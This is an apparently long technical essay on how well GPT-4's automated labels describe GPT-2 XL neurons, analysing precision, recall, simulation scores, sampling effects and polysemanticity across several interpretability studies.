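Boggust and colleagues also dispute that a formal language requires much training. They gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features and asked for three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. After a short introduction, the participants did at least as well with the structured descriptions as with the plain-English labels on nine features. One participant who read the plain-English label for the "p.m." feature took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". Because all the participants were AI experts, the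 results are weak evidence about other readers.

Plain English was clearly better for two features. One was active on days of the week in full sentences. Its structured description contained only the category, so many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature weakly. The plain-English description, "Days of the week indicating specific events", led participants to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly. The models also made mistakes in the unfamiliar structured language.

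A field is also only as exact as the word that names it. The field "musician" described a feature active on names such as "Taylor Swift", but a reader could reasonably expect it to be active on "guitarist". The structure removes "specifically" and "related to", but someone still has to decide what belongs in each category.

Fully explicit rules avoid that decision, but a description can need too many of them to take in at a glance. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features of GPT-2 Small's attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Its rules name pairs of items in the text, such as "if" followed later by "then". Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description.

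The closest work to the original suggestion is *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026), in which a language model wrote Python programs to reproduce the behavior of attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Anyone can run such a program on new text and see exactly what it predicts, but it can still be the wrong description of the head. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, the program that fitted best was one the language model had written for a different head.

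## What the test found in 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. The results therefore apply only to the top 0.6% of GPT-4's labels, and the rest may not be as good.

### Precision, recall and F1

The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56.

Suppose a neuron is labeled "days of the week" and the label is typical of the sample. If someone writes a sentence with a day in it, there is about a one in three chance that the neuron will be inactive on that day. In a passage where the neuron is active, there is only an even chance that the label describes the word that activated it. The second kind of error is more serious for anyone using the neuron as a detector, since half of its detections would be of something else.

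These are averages, and Huang and colleagues do not report how widely the labels varied. An average precision of 0.64 could come from 300 mediocre labels, or from 192 perfect ones and 108 useless ones. Someone looking at a single label cannot tell whether it is perfect, mediocre or useless.

Precision and recall were probably good or bad together in most labels, because the reported mean F1 of 0.56 is what a single label with average precision (0.64) and average recall (0.50) would get. If half of the labels had been far too narrow, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, and the other half far too broad, with a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.75, the averages would have been the same but the mean F1 would have been only 0.40. This inference doesn't hold if Huang and colleagues calculated F1 from the two averages instead of label by label.

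Pairing each label with a randomly chosen neuron gave a baseline F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's labels are clearly much better than chance. But the baseline is surprisingly low. In a test with 20 sentences of each kind, a neuron that was above zero on just 5% of the words that fit the label would get an F1 of about 0.05. Either random neurons are above zero on fewer than 5% of these words, or the cut-off used in practice was slightly higher than zero.

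Labels about written form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. The overall average of 0.64 implies that about one label in eight was about written form, although rounding allows anything from 6% to 19%. These labels probably did better because there is little doubt about which words fit a label about spelling. Huang and colleagues don't give separate recall figures for the two kinds.

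They conclude that it would be "risky to depend on these explanations for downstream tasks", but that the labels can still help researchers explore hypotheses about a model.

### Does a higher score mean a better label?

Within the sample, F1 and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. With 300 labels, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.06, so the true value for all 1,700 labels is probably between −0.2 and 0. A higher score is therefore no reason to trust a label more among those that score at least 0.8. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 would leave a researcher with fewer labels and no reason to expect them to be more accurate.

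The score may still be useful, because the sample leaves out the great majority of labels, which scored below 0.8. Suppose the average F1 were 0.1 for labels scoring about 0.1, 0.35 for those scoring about 0.5, and 0.56 for those scoring above 0.8. The score would then separate bad labels from passable ones very well, even if it had no correlation with F1 in the top group.

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. If the correlation across all labels is ρ, and the scores in the selected group are u times as spread out as the scores of all labels, the correlation to expect within the group is

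ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For example, assume that ρ is 0.6 and that the standard deviation is 0.2 for all scores and 0.05 for scores above 0.8. Then u is 0.25, and the expected correlation in the top group is only 0.18. The observed −0.1 is too far below that for chance to explain easily. But the formula assumes that F1 rises linearly with the score, and the relationship may level off near the top. The overall correlation may also be weak. To find out, someone would have to run the same test on labels from the whole range, perhaps 100 from each fifth of the scale.

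An unsound formula probably doesn't explain why the two measures disagree. Oikarinen and colleagues put 18 measures of label quality through two basic checks, and correlation and F1 were among the five that passed, while OpenAI's top-and-random sampling failed.

### Groups of neurons

A label that describes one neuron poorly might still describe several neurons acting together well. To test this, Huang and colleagues found the neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to each label. They then combined these neurons with a linear probe and measured how well the label predicted when the group was active. For comparison, they trained probes on randomly chosen neurons from a given layer.

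| Neurons | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

With 16 neurons, the probe reaches an F1 of 0.73 when the labels are used to choose the group, only 0.04 higher than when the neurons are picked at random. Nearly all of the 0.73 is therefore due to the probe. On its own, that score could be mistaken for evidence that GPT-4's labels had located the neurons that represent a concept.

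Random groups can score well for two reasons. Information about a concept is often spread over many neurons, so a probe can combine weak signals from almost any sixteen. A probe that gives a positive value on nearly every input can also get a fairly high F1. If half of the test inputs fit the label, a probe that is positive on every input gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The 0.69 for 16 random neurons may therefore reflect very little information about the concept.

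Huang and colleagues infer from the shrinking margin that the smaller groups already include most of the relevant neurons. Poor labels may also help shrink the margin. The researchers mention no minimum score for the neurons they added, and only about one label in 180 scores 0.8 or more, so many of the added neurons probably have labels that fit them badly.

### Why recall is not a frequency in ordinary text

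The figures also depend on the test's design. Huang and colleagues did not publish results for other designs, so the examples below are calculations with invented neurons.

Random text may not activate a neuron or feature at all. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a feature that responds only to Socrates and Los Angeles. Researchers therefore have to collect activating inputs on purpose, and how many they include alongside random text can affect the result.

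Suppose a researcher writes 20 sentences that fit a label, and the neuron is active on 13 of them. The researcher then adds passages that activate the neuron but don't fit the label, and calculates everything on the combined set.

| Added passages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

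The neuron and the label are the same in every row. Adding 13 passages gives almost the same result as the published averages, but adding 50 would give a recall of 0.21. If every label got the same number of added passages, recall would also rise and fall automatically with precision, which would be another explanation for why the two seem correlated in the 300 labels.

Keeping the two sets separate avoids this problem, but the result may still differ from the result on ordinary text. In Huang and colleagues' example for the label "color-related words", five of the 20 activating words fit the label, so recall is 0.25 if each word counts once. If each color word appeared 100 times in the corpus and each of the others 10 times, the label would cover 77% of the neuron's activations on these words. If the frequencies were reversed, it would cover 3%.

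A recall of 0.50 means that the labels missed half of the activating inputs in this test. This is good evidence that the neurons often respond to things their labels leave out, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in typical text.

Precision is less sensitive to the mix of passages because it is calculated only from those that fit the label. But it depends on which fitting words GPT-3.5 chose and on the sentences it wrote around them.

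### The cut-off at zero

Raising the cut-off for an active neuron lowers precision or leaves it unchanged, because the written sentences stay the same and fewer of them may count as hits. Recall usually rises, because strong activations tend to fit a label better than weak ones.

In an invented example, a neuron labeled "color-related words" has an activation above 0 in 13 of 20 written sentences, but above 1 in only 9. Of 40 separate passages that activate the neuron, 20 contain a color word. Its activation is above 1 in 16 of the 40, and 13 of those 16 contain a color word.

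| Cut-off | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 20/40 = 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 13/16 = 0.81 | 0.58 |

F1 barely changes, but the label now looks too broad instead of somewhat too narrow. The right cut-off depends on whether the reader wants to know when the neuron activates at all, which calls for zero, or only when it responds strongly, which calls for a higher value.

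Some evidence suggests that weak activations in GPT-2 XL are hard to describe with any short label. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, had a language model write five descriptions for each neuron, using texts from a chosen part of its activation range. They measured how often a text written to fit the description had a higher average activation than a random text, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 for the top quarter of the range and 0.69 for the bottom quarter. Descriptions written from random sentences scored 0.68, so the texts from the bottom quarter seem to have given the model almost no useful information. If so, counting weak activations lowers the recall of nearly every label, good or bad.

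The probe experiment suggests that the cut-off of zero isn't the main reason for the low F1. A one-neuron probe with a positive weight just replaces zero with a learned cut-off, and this raised F1 only from 0.56 to 0.60. The probe was not trained to maximize F1, so the best cut-off might do somewhat better.

Any single cut-off also discards information about how strongly a neuron responds. OpenAI's researchers note this problem with their own precision and recall figures in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Some of their features were active on so many tokens that predicting whether they were active was trivial, although predicting how strongly would have been harder. They proposed a second measure that also uses the predicted values.

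### How reliable are 20 sentences?

Twenty sentences are too few to judge one label. If the neuron is active on 13 of them, the measured precision is 0.65, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.82. Two labels with measured precisions of 0.55 and 0.75 could easily have the same true precision. Cutting the standard error from about 0.11 to 0.05 would take roughly 90 sentences per label.

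Even these estimates assume the sentences are independent. When GPT-3.5 lists "crucial" twice or gives several near-synonyms, the neuron is likely to respond to them similarly, so 20 sentences may contain only as much information as 12 or 15 independent ones.

Larger tests can also be imprecise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), which evaluates descriptions of neurons in vision models, used 180 inputs per neuron and three human raters per input. The expected error in its estimated correlation was still about 20% to 25%, depending on how the ratings were combined, though some of that error comes from the raters.

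The 300 labels had an average precision of 0.64, which should be within about 0.05 of the average for all 1,700 high-scoring labels. That margin assumes every label is either perfect or worthless, the case in which the average depends most on which labels were sampled. Sampling error is therefore far too small to explain why the average falls so short of 1. The margin doesn't account for any systematic bias in the sentences, which testing more labels wouldn't remove.

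### Reruns and replies

No one appears to have published a rerun of the test on these 300 labels, or a reply to it from OpenAI's researchers. At least two members of the OpenAI project, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, knew about the work, since Huang and colleagues thank them for discussing the evaluation framework. They presented the paper in December 2023 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

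The closest thing to a reply is a passage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, published in June 2024. Six of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's original paper also co-wrote this one. It doesn't cite the Stanford-led test, but it concedes that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall", and that overly broad labels can therefore score well. It adds that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator takes an extremely large amount of compute. For their own features, the researchers used a method that needs less compute, based on the token graphs of Foote and colleagues.

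OpenAI's researchers expected good recall and poor precision, but Huang and colleagues found that recall was lower than precision. These results may be compatible, because the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations, while Huang and colleagues' test counts every activation above zero. For the color neuron, raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 changes whether precision or recall is lower.

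The closest thing to a rerun is Kopf and colleagues' comparison of their own descriptions with OpenAI's labels. They chose 60 GPT-2 XL neurons at random, 20 each from layers 0, 20 and 40, without regard to the simulation score. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote ten texts for each label, and the researchers compared the neuron's average activation on these with its average on 1,000 random texts. A text written to fit the label had the higher activation 64% of the time (95% confidence interval 56% to 73%). When they assigned their own descriptions to the wrong neurons, the figure was 52%.

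This suggests that even GPT-4's ordinary labels contain some information about their neurons. It can't be used to check the average precision of 0.64, and the two numbers match only by coincidence. Kopf and colleagues averaged the activation over texts of up to 512 tokens, so a neuron that responds strongly to a single word might hardly stand out. Their measure, AUC, also failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

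## Contrast sentences and the contexts that labels miss

GPT-4 labeled one GPT-2 XL neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". To test whether smallness affects the neuron's activation, Huang and colleagues made 18 pairs of sentences, replacing an adjective meaning small or unimportant with an opposite one. For example, "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" becomes "The pandemic had a drastic impact on the economy", and a "minor turning point" becomes a "major turning point". If the label were right, the neuron would be active on the first adjective in each pair and inactive on the second, but its activations on the two sets of adjectives had similar distributions.

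Some pairs differ in more than one place. For example, "unimpressive color changes and simple details" becomes "striking color changes and intricate details". These extra differences mostly don't affect the comparison, because the researchers measured the activation at the adjective, where later words can't change it. Apart from "a" and "an", the text before the adjective differs in only one pair, where an exhibition "received no recognition" in one version and "received recognition" in the other. The similar activations are therefore good evidence that the neuron responds to both small and large changes.

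A better label might be "words for the size of a change". But the pairs vary only the direction of the adjective, so they can't show whether the neuron responds to size or to any adjective that describes an effect. Testing this would require a third version of each sentence, such as "The pandemic had a local impact on the economy".

### What the top excerpts could not show

The five top excerpts used to write the label can show that "minor" activates the neuron, but they contain no evidence about "major" unless one of them includes the word.

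The five excerpts can all be about small changes even if the neuron responds to large ones too, because they come from the extreme end of the range, where a slight difference in strength has a large effect. Suppose 300 excerpts mention a small change and 300 a large one, and activations on the small ones average half a standard deviation higher. The two distributions overlap heavily, yet about 80% of the very strongest activations are on small changes, and all five excerpts are about small changes a third of the time. If both kinds activated the neuron equally strongly, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

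If the neuron is active on the adjective in all 36 sentences, the label has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 on them. Someone who tested the label only on sentences that fit it would not find the error either, because every small change they tried would activate the neuron, as the label predicts.

### The weekday neuron

Huang and colleagues found that another neuron, labeled "days of the week", is also consistently active on internet platforms such as "Google" or "Facebook" when they follow the word "on". The label's false alarms involve days of the week without "on" before them.

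| | After "on" | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Day of the week** | hits | false alarms |
| **"Google" or "Facebook"** | missed activations | correct rejections, presumably |

The neuron seems to respond to a pattern in which a name follows "on" with no article between them. GPT-4's label describes the names that appear most often in this pattern but leaves out the pattern. As a result, the label is too broad, since it covers "Thursday is my day off", and too narrow, since it excludes "on Facebook".

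Changing the label to "days of the week after 'on'" would remove the false alarms but still miss the platforms. "Days of the week and internet platforms" would cover the missed activations, but it would keep the existing false alarms and add new ones, such as "Google is hiring". A researcher who saw only the missed activations might well choose this label, because it is the obvious way to extend the original.

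If 12 of GPT-3.5's 20 sentences for the original label contain "on Monday" or a similar phrase, and the other eight contain phrases like "every Friday", precision is 0.6. The instruction not to start a sentence with the listed word probably led to more sentences with "on", which would make this label look better than it is.

The rule about "on" may also have exceptions. Huang and colleagues' published examples of errors include a neuron labeled "days of the week" that is active on "every Wednesday evening" and inactive on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. This may be a different neuron with the same label, but if it is the same one, "on" doesn't fully explain when it is active.

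### Other labels that describe the wrong pattern

The published examples give one hit, one false alarm and one missed activation for each of eight labels. One sentence of each kind is not enough to establish what a neuron responds to, but several examples suggest a specific mistake.

One neuron has the label "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". It is active on "most" in a sentence about a rare event "for most people", but inactive on it in "She is the most talented artist in the group". Only the second sentence uses "most" to compare. The neuron may respond to "most" as a quantity, in which case the part of the label about comparison describes the use that does not activate the neuron.

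The label "verbs related to movement or running out of something" is odd because its two halves have little in common. The neuron is active on "He decided to run to the store" and inactive on "The clever fox managed to evade capture". The neuron may respond just to the word "run", and GPT-4 may have described two of the word's meanings instead of naming the word. The label would then produce false alarms on "walk", "evade" and "use up", even though it fits every excerpt that GPT-4 saw.

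A third neuron, labeled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", is active on "They blamed themselves for the failure" and inactive on "She prepared herself for the interview". It might respond only to plural pronouns, or only to pronouns in sentences about blame. These two unrelated sentences differ in both respects, so they can't show which guess is right. A contrast pair would change only one. For example, "She blamed herself for the failure" makes the pronoun in the first sentence singular but keeps the blame. The neuron is also active on part of the word "doorknob", which neither guess explains.

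### How common each kind of error is

Huang and colleagues read 100 labels with missed activations. For at least six, the neuron was active on the opposite of what the label describes. A neuron labeled "the word 'below' and phrases related to it" was active on "above", and one with a label about continuation was active on "ended".

Opposites are a natural source of error because they appear in nearly the same contexts. Almost any sentence that can contain "minor" can also contain "major", so a model that learns from context will tend to treat the two words alike. The problem is probably worse than the count of six in 100. Many labels, such as "days of the week", have no opposite. For those that do, the researchers could notice the error only if the opposite appeared in the passages they had collected, because they didn't write contrast pairs for all 100 labels.

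Most of the errors were of another kind, in which the neurons were active on inputs that were unrelated to the label but had something in common with each other. Huang and colleagues give no exact count of these errors, or of errors like the weekday neuron's, where the inputs share the same grammar.

Changing a few words can correct a label that describes only one end of a scale or leaves out a preposition. But if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, whoever writes the label has to find them all first.

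### Polysemantic neurons as an explanation

Huang and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic and that GPT-4's labels cover only some of the concepts they respond to. This was the usual view at the time. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, and gave the example of a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

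If a neuron responds equally often to two unrelated concepts and the label names only one, recall is 0.5. With three concepts, it is 0.33. A modest amount of mixing could therefore explain the average recall of the 300 labels.

A neuron's responding to several concepts would not explain its label's false alarms, since a label that names only one of those concepts can still have perfect precision. Explaining false alarms as well requires the broader theory of superposition, which says that a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept by a combination of neurons, and that each neuron takes part in several combinations. A single neuron might then be active on only some instances of a concept, with other neurons covering the rest. But a false alarm can have a much simpler cause, such as a label that leaves out "on".

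Judging whether two inputs are unrelated is also hard. For example, "Facebook" and days of the week can follow the same preposition, which is easy to overlook. The 15 words that GPT-3.5 rejected in the example for "color-related words" also show the difficulty. Four concern direction or position ("north", "south", "central", "middle"), four concern size or shape ("long", "narrow", "big", "small"), and four are place names or parts of them ("los", "san", "phoenix", "hawaii"). The other three are "opened", "newly" and "grandchildren".

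The words in this list could represent four or five separate concepts, or only one, since most of them, including the colors, can begin a place name, as in North Carolina, Long Beach or Green Bay. If the single concept is place names, the label is wrong rather than incomplete. However, a neuron with the same label was active on a sky in shades of "violet and pink", which doesn't fit this guess. The list alone doesn't show which reading is correct, and the same is true of the missed activations that Huang and colleagues classed as unrelated.

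### Evidence from newer models

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers have greatly overestimated how polysemantic neurons are. He started the OpenAI project that produced GPT-4's labels and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

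A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In models like Qwen3, each activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If a neuron is positive on legal text and negative on recipes, each pole corresponds to one kind of text. Treating the poles separately makes such a neuron look much simpler, but it would make little difference for GPT-2 XL, whose activations are never far below zero.

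Cammarata thinks much of the remaining mixture comes from neurons that start with one function and extend it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responds to the *Titanic* and to other contexts that look unrelated, but in many of them the next word is "boat". The labeling tool missed this because it used only the text before the activation. GPT-4 was given some of the text that followed, but was not instructed to look for a pattern there.

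This plausibly explains the antonyms and the weekday neuron, since in both cases one broader description covers inputs that the label treats as different. But a neuron can have one main job in Cammarata's sense and still have a label with low recall. If the label is "the letters 'iy'", it misses every activation on "do it yourself", even if the connection makes sense to someone who watched the neuron develop.

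Shone and Dunlap give a clearer example in the first part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (November 2026). A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have almost nothing in common, but on both the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (John the Ripper and the apostle John). An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention John.

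Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings because it concerns what a neuron adds to the model's output, not which inputs activate it. The John neuron would still look polysemantic to someone who read only its inputs. If many GPT-2 XL neurons are like it, the activations their labels miss may serve a common purpose that a label describing inputs could not easily express.

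None of these figures comes from GPT-2 XL, and there is reason to doubt they would apply to it. Cammarata's own work on image-recognition models suggests that architecture strongly affects how interpretable neurons are. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early model, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and lacks some later changes to language models, so its neurons may really be more mixed than Qwen3's. The essay's only figure for GPT-2 XL comes from the original OpenAI project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

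Christopher Potts, who worked on the Stanford-led test, is unconvinced even about newer models. He regards the Goodfire researcher's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review* reporting. Zhengxuan Wu, who also worked on the test, has helped revive interest in neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as sparse-autoencoder features. That makes neurons useful for tracing which parts of a model produce an answer, but it doesn't mean that a short phrase can describe each one.

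### Do weak activations matter?

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends partly on how far down the range of activations one looks. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons had no arbitrary mixtures among their strong activations. The *Titanic* neuron activates weakly on stories about other voyages and technology of the period, such as steam engines. With Huang and colleagues' cut-off of zero, the steam engines would count as errors in the label "the *Titanic*".

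Arguably, such errors don't matter because weak activations have little effect on the model. Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's collaborators, tested that effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that stronger activations were easier to describe, although they call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

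The descriptions could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. The label "small or minor changes" might also do well on such a test, although it fails on contrast pairs.

Weak activations seem to matter more in smaller models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, while the largest (27 billion) needed 21.5%. The share also fell with size in the three other families of dense models, meaning those that are not mixtures of experts. GPT-2 XL is a dense model with 1.5 billion parameters, so if it follows the same pattern, it needs far more of its weaker activations than the model that Tigges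 and colleagues studied.

Sorting the missed activations of the 300 neurons by strength could show how polysemantic the neurons are. If the unrelated words disappear above a moderate cut-off, the labels describe what the neurons mainly respond to and miss only weaker activations. If words like "opened" and "grandchildren" activate the color neuron as strongly as "blue" does, the neuron responds either to several unrelated things or to a single pattern that GPT-4 failed to recognize. Contrast pairs built around the strongest of these words could help tell which.

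## Why a label can score above 0.8 and still fail

A false alarm can lower a label's simulation score only if it occurs in one of the ten scoring excerpts. Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron that is active only on "2000" to show how unlikely this can be. The neuron's label is "year 2000 and 2001", so every "2001" is a false alarm. In a test with equal numbers of the two years, the label has a precision of 0.5.

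### Errors in rare text

Let n be the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001". A random excerpt lacks it with probability 1 − n, and five random excerpts all lack it with probability (1 − n)⁵. The chance that at least one of the five contains it is therefore

1 − (1 − n)⁵

which is about 5n when n is small. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", this chance is 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the random excerpts contain nothing to distinguish the faulty label from the correct one, and the faulty label can get a perfect score.

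| Share of excerpts with the false alarm | Chance that five random excerpts include it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 41% |

A word would have to appear in about 13% of excerpts for the five random excerpts to have an even chance of including it. If a word appears in 0.1% of excerpts, a researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts, or 192,000 tokens, per neuron to have a 95% chance of finding it. OpenAI used 640 tokens per neuron, half of them from random excerpts.

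Even when a false alarm occurs, it may lower the score only slightly. Suppose the neuron is equally active on one "2000" in each of the five top-activating excerpts, and one random excerpt contains "2001". The score falls from 1 to 0.91. A second false alarm lowers it to 0.84, and a third brings it below 0.8.

The argument is weaker if false alarms tend to occur in the same texts as hits, because the formula counts only the five random excerpts. The top-activating excerpts in this example all contain "2000", and a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001. If a tenth of such texts do, there is a 41% chance that the error will show up in the top-activating excerpts.

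### What the score would be on ordinary text

Besides the problem with the excerpts, correlation itself might be a poor measure of a label. To separate these two problems, we can work out what correlation a label would get on a large random sample of ordinary text.

Assume that the neuron is simply on or off at each token, and that the simulator predicts "on" exactly where the label applies. Let A be the share of tokens on which the neuron is active, L the share that the label covers, and H the share where both are true. Precision is then H/L and recall is H/A. For yes-or-no values, the Pearson correlation becomes

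r = (H − AL) / √[A(1 − A) × L(1 − L)]

If both the activations and the label's concept are rare, AL is tiny compared with H, and 1 − A and 1 − L are both close to 1. This leaves

r ≈ H / √(AL) = √(precision × recall)

With a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, r is about √0.32 ≈ 0.57, almost the same as the F1 of 0.56 in the Stanford-led test. The approximation is close for moderately rare concepts. The exact formula gives 0.56 if the neuron is active on 1% of tokens and 0.52 if it is active on 10%.

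To score at least 0.8 on such a sample, a label would need precision times recall to be at least 0.64. Neither could be below 0.64, and a label with a precision of exactly 0.64 would need perfect recall.

All 300 labels in the Stanford-led test scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's excerpts. The same formula would give a typical label about 0.57 on ordinary text, so most of the gap between the labels' scores and their test results seems to come from the choice of excerpts rather than the use of a correlation. Simulator mistakes don't explain the gap either, because they would normally lower the score.

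This estimate applies two averages over 300 labels to a single label. It also assumes that the labels' precision and recall would be the same in ordinary text as in the test, which may be wrong. If "2000" is ten times as common as "2001", the label "year 2000 and 2001" has a precision of 0.91 in ordinary text, and even a very large random sample would give it a score of 0.95. That label might be good enough for a researcher who wants to find passages about the year 2000, but it would mislead one who wants to know what the neuron detects.

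The most doubtful assumption is that activations are either on or off. Real activations vary in strength, and a label can get a high correlation by predicting only the strong ones. This mainly affects recall, because the label misses the weak activations.

Chen gives some direct evidence, from 49 sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, that the choice of text affects the score. The same scorer, Jev, predicted activations both on short snippets centered on each feature's strongest activations and on ordinary web text cut at random points. For 44 of the 49 features, the score was higher on the snippets. The features ranked in roughly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the snippets and the web text also differed in length, so how Chen selected the text may not explain the whole difference in scores.

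### Labels that are wrong on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scoring methods can detect a bad label by making good ones worse. They started with a neuron's correct concept and a record of which inputs contain that concept. In the *extra-labels test*, they added random inputs to the record until it was twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. In the *missing-labels test*, they deleted a random half of the record, which imitates a label that is too narrow. (The "labels" in these names are entries in the record and not descriptions of neurons.)

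A sound scoring method should give the altered record a lower score than the original. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled all scores to a 0-to-1 range and counted the neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A method passed if this happened for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

The tests covered eight settings, six with image models and two with language models (GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL). Most of the units were outputs whose correct concept is known in advance, such as the output for one image category or one possible next token. For hidden neurons in the image models, the researchers treated the best-matching category as correct.

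The correlation was computed both on uniformly sampled inputs and on a top-and-random sample of 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% and 25 random ones. The table gives the share of neurons whose score fell.

| Sample | Too narrow, all settings | Too broad, all settings | Too narrow, GPT-2 XL | Too broad, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.4% | 99.9% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 74.7% | 50.7% |

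With uniform sampling, the correlation detected nearly every bad record. With top-and-random sampling, it often missed the broad ones, and for GPT-2 XL it did no better than chance. The GPT-2 XL units here are the outputs for the 500 most common tokens, not the feed-forward neurons that GPT-4 labeled.

Top-and-random sampling can give a high score to a label that is too broad because half of the sample consists of strong activations. The label makes no mistakes there, since it covers everything the neuron responds to. Its false alarms can only show up in the random half, and they seldom do if the concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the sampling makes the correlation behave more like recall, which they say is why labels with very high simulation scores had low F1 scores in the Stanford-led test.

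They also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, and varied how common the concept is. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, marking it as present in twice as many creates false alarms on another 1%. By Huang and colleagues' reasoning, 25 random inputs should include at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22.2%. In the simulation, the score fell 22.6% of the time.

| How often the concept occurs | Score fell, uniform | Score fell, top-and-random | Chance of a false alarm in 25 random inputs |
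|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The close match shows that, for ideal neurons, the rarity of false alarms accounts for nearly all of the failure. The simulation also supports the square-root formula. Doubling the record halves precision and leaves recall at 1, so the correlation should fall from 1 to √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Because a correlation runs from −1 to 1, rescaling the score halves this drop to 0.146. The simulated drop was 0.1465, with uniform sampling and a concept that occurs in 0.1% of inputs.

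OpenAI's version of top-and-random sampling probably exposed more false alarms than the version in these tests. In the language-model settings, the random half of the sample here contains only 25 tokens, whereas OpenAI's five random excerpts contain 320. If false alarms occur on 0.1% of all tokens, 25 random tokens include at least one about 2.5% of the time, and 320 do about 27% of the time. But a label can still score above 0.9 with one false alarm among 640 tokens, so OpenAI's larger sample would not have kept many of these labels out of the top group.

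One could object to the tests because real labels aren't wrong at random. If a neuron detects dogs and its label says "animals", the false alarms are cats and horses rather than random pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier, replacing each category with the next broader one in a standard hierarchy of English nouns. Top-and-random scoring missed 30% of these errors, compared with 53% for random additions to the same neurons' records. Uniform scoring missed less than 0.5% of the broader-category errors.

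### Neurons whose correct label is known

In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each scoring method could pick out the correct label from a list. They paired every neuron with every candidate label, scored each pair, and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They measured this with the area under a precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing.

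Averaged over ten settings, uniform correlation reached 0.88 and top-and-random correlation reached 0.66. For GPT-2 XL's output neurons, the figures were 0.999 and 0.77.

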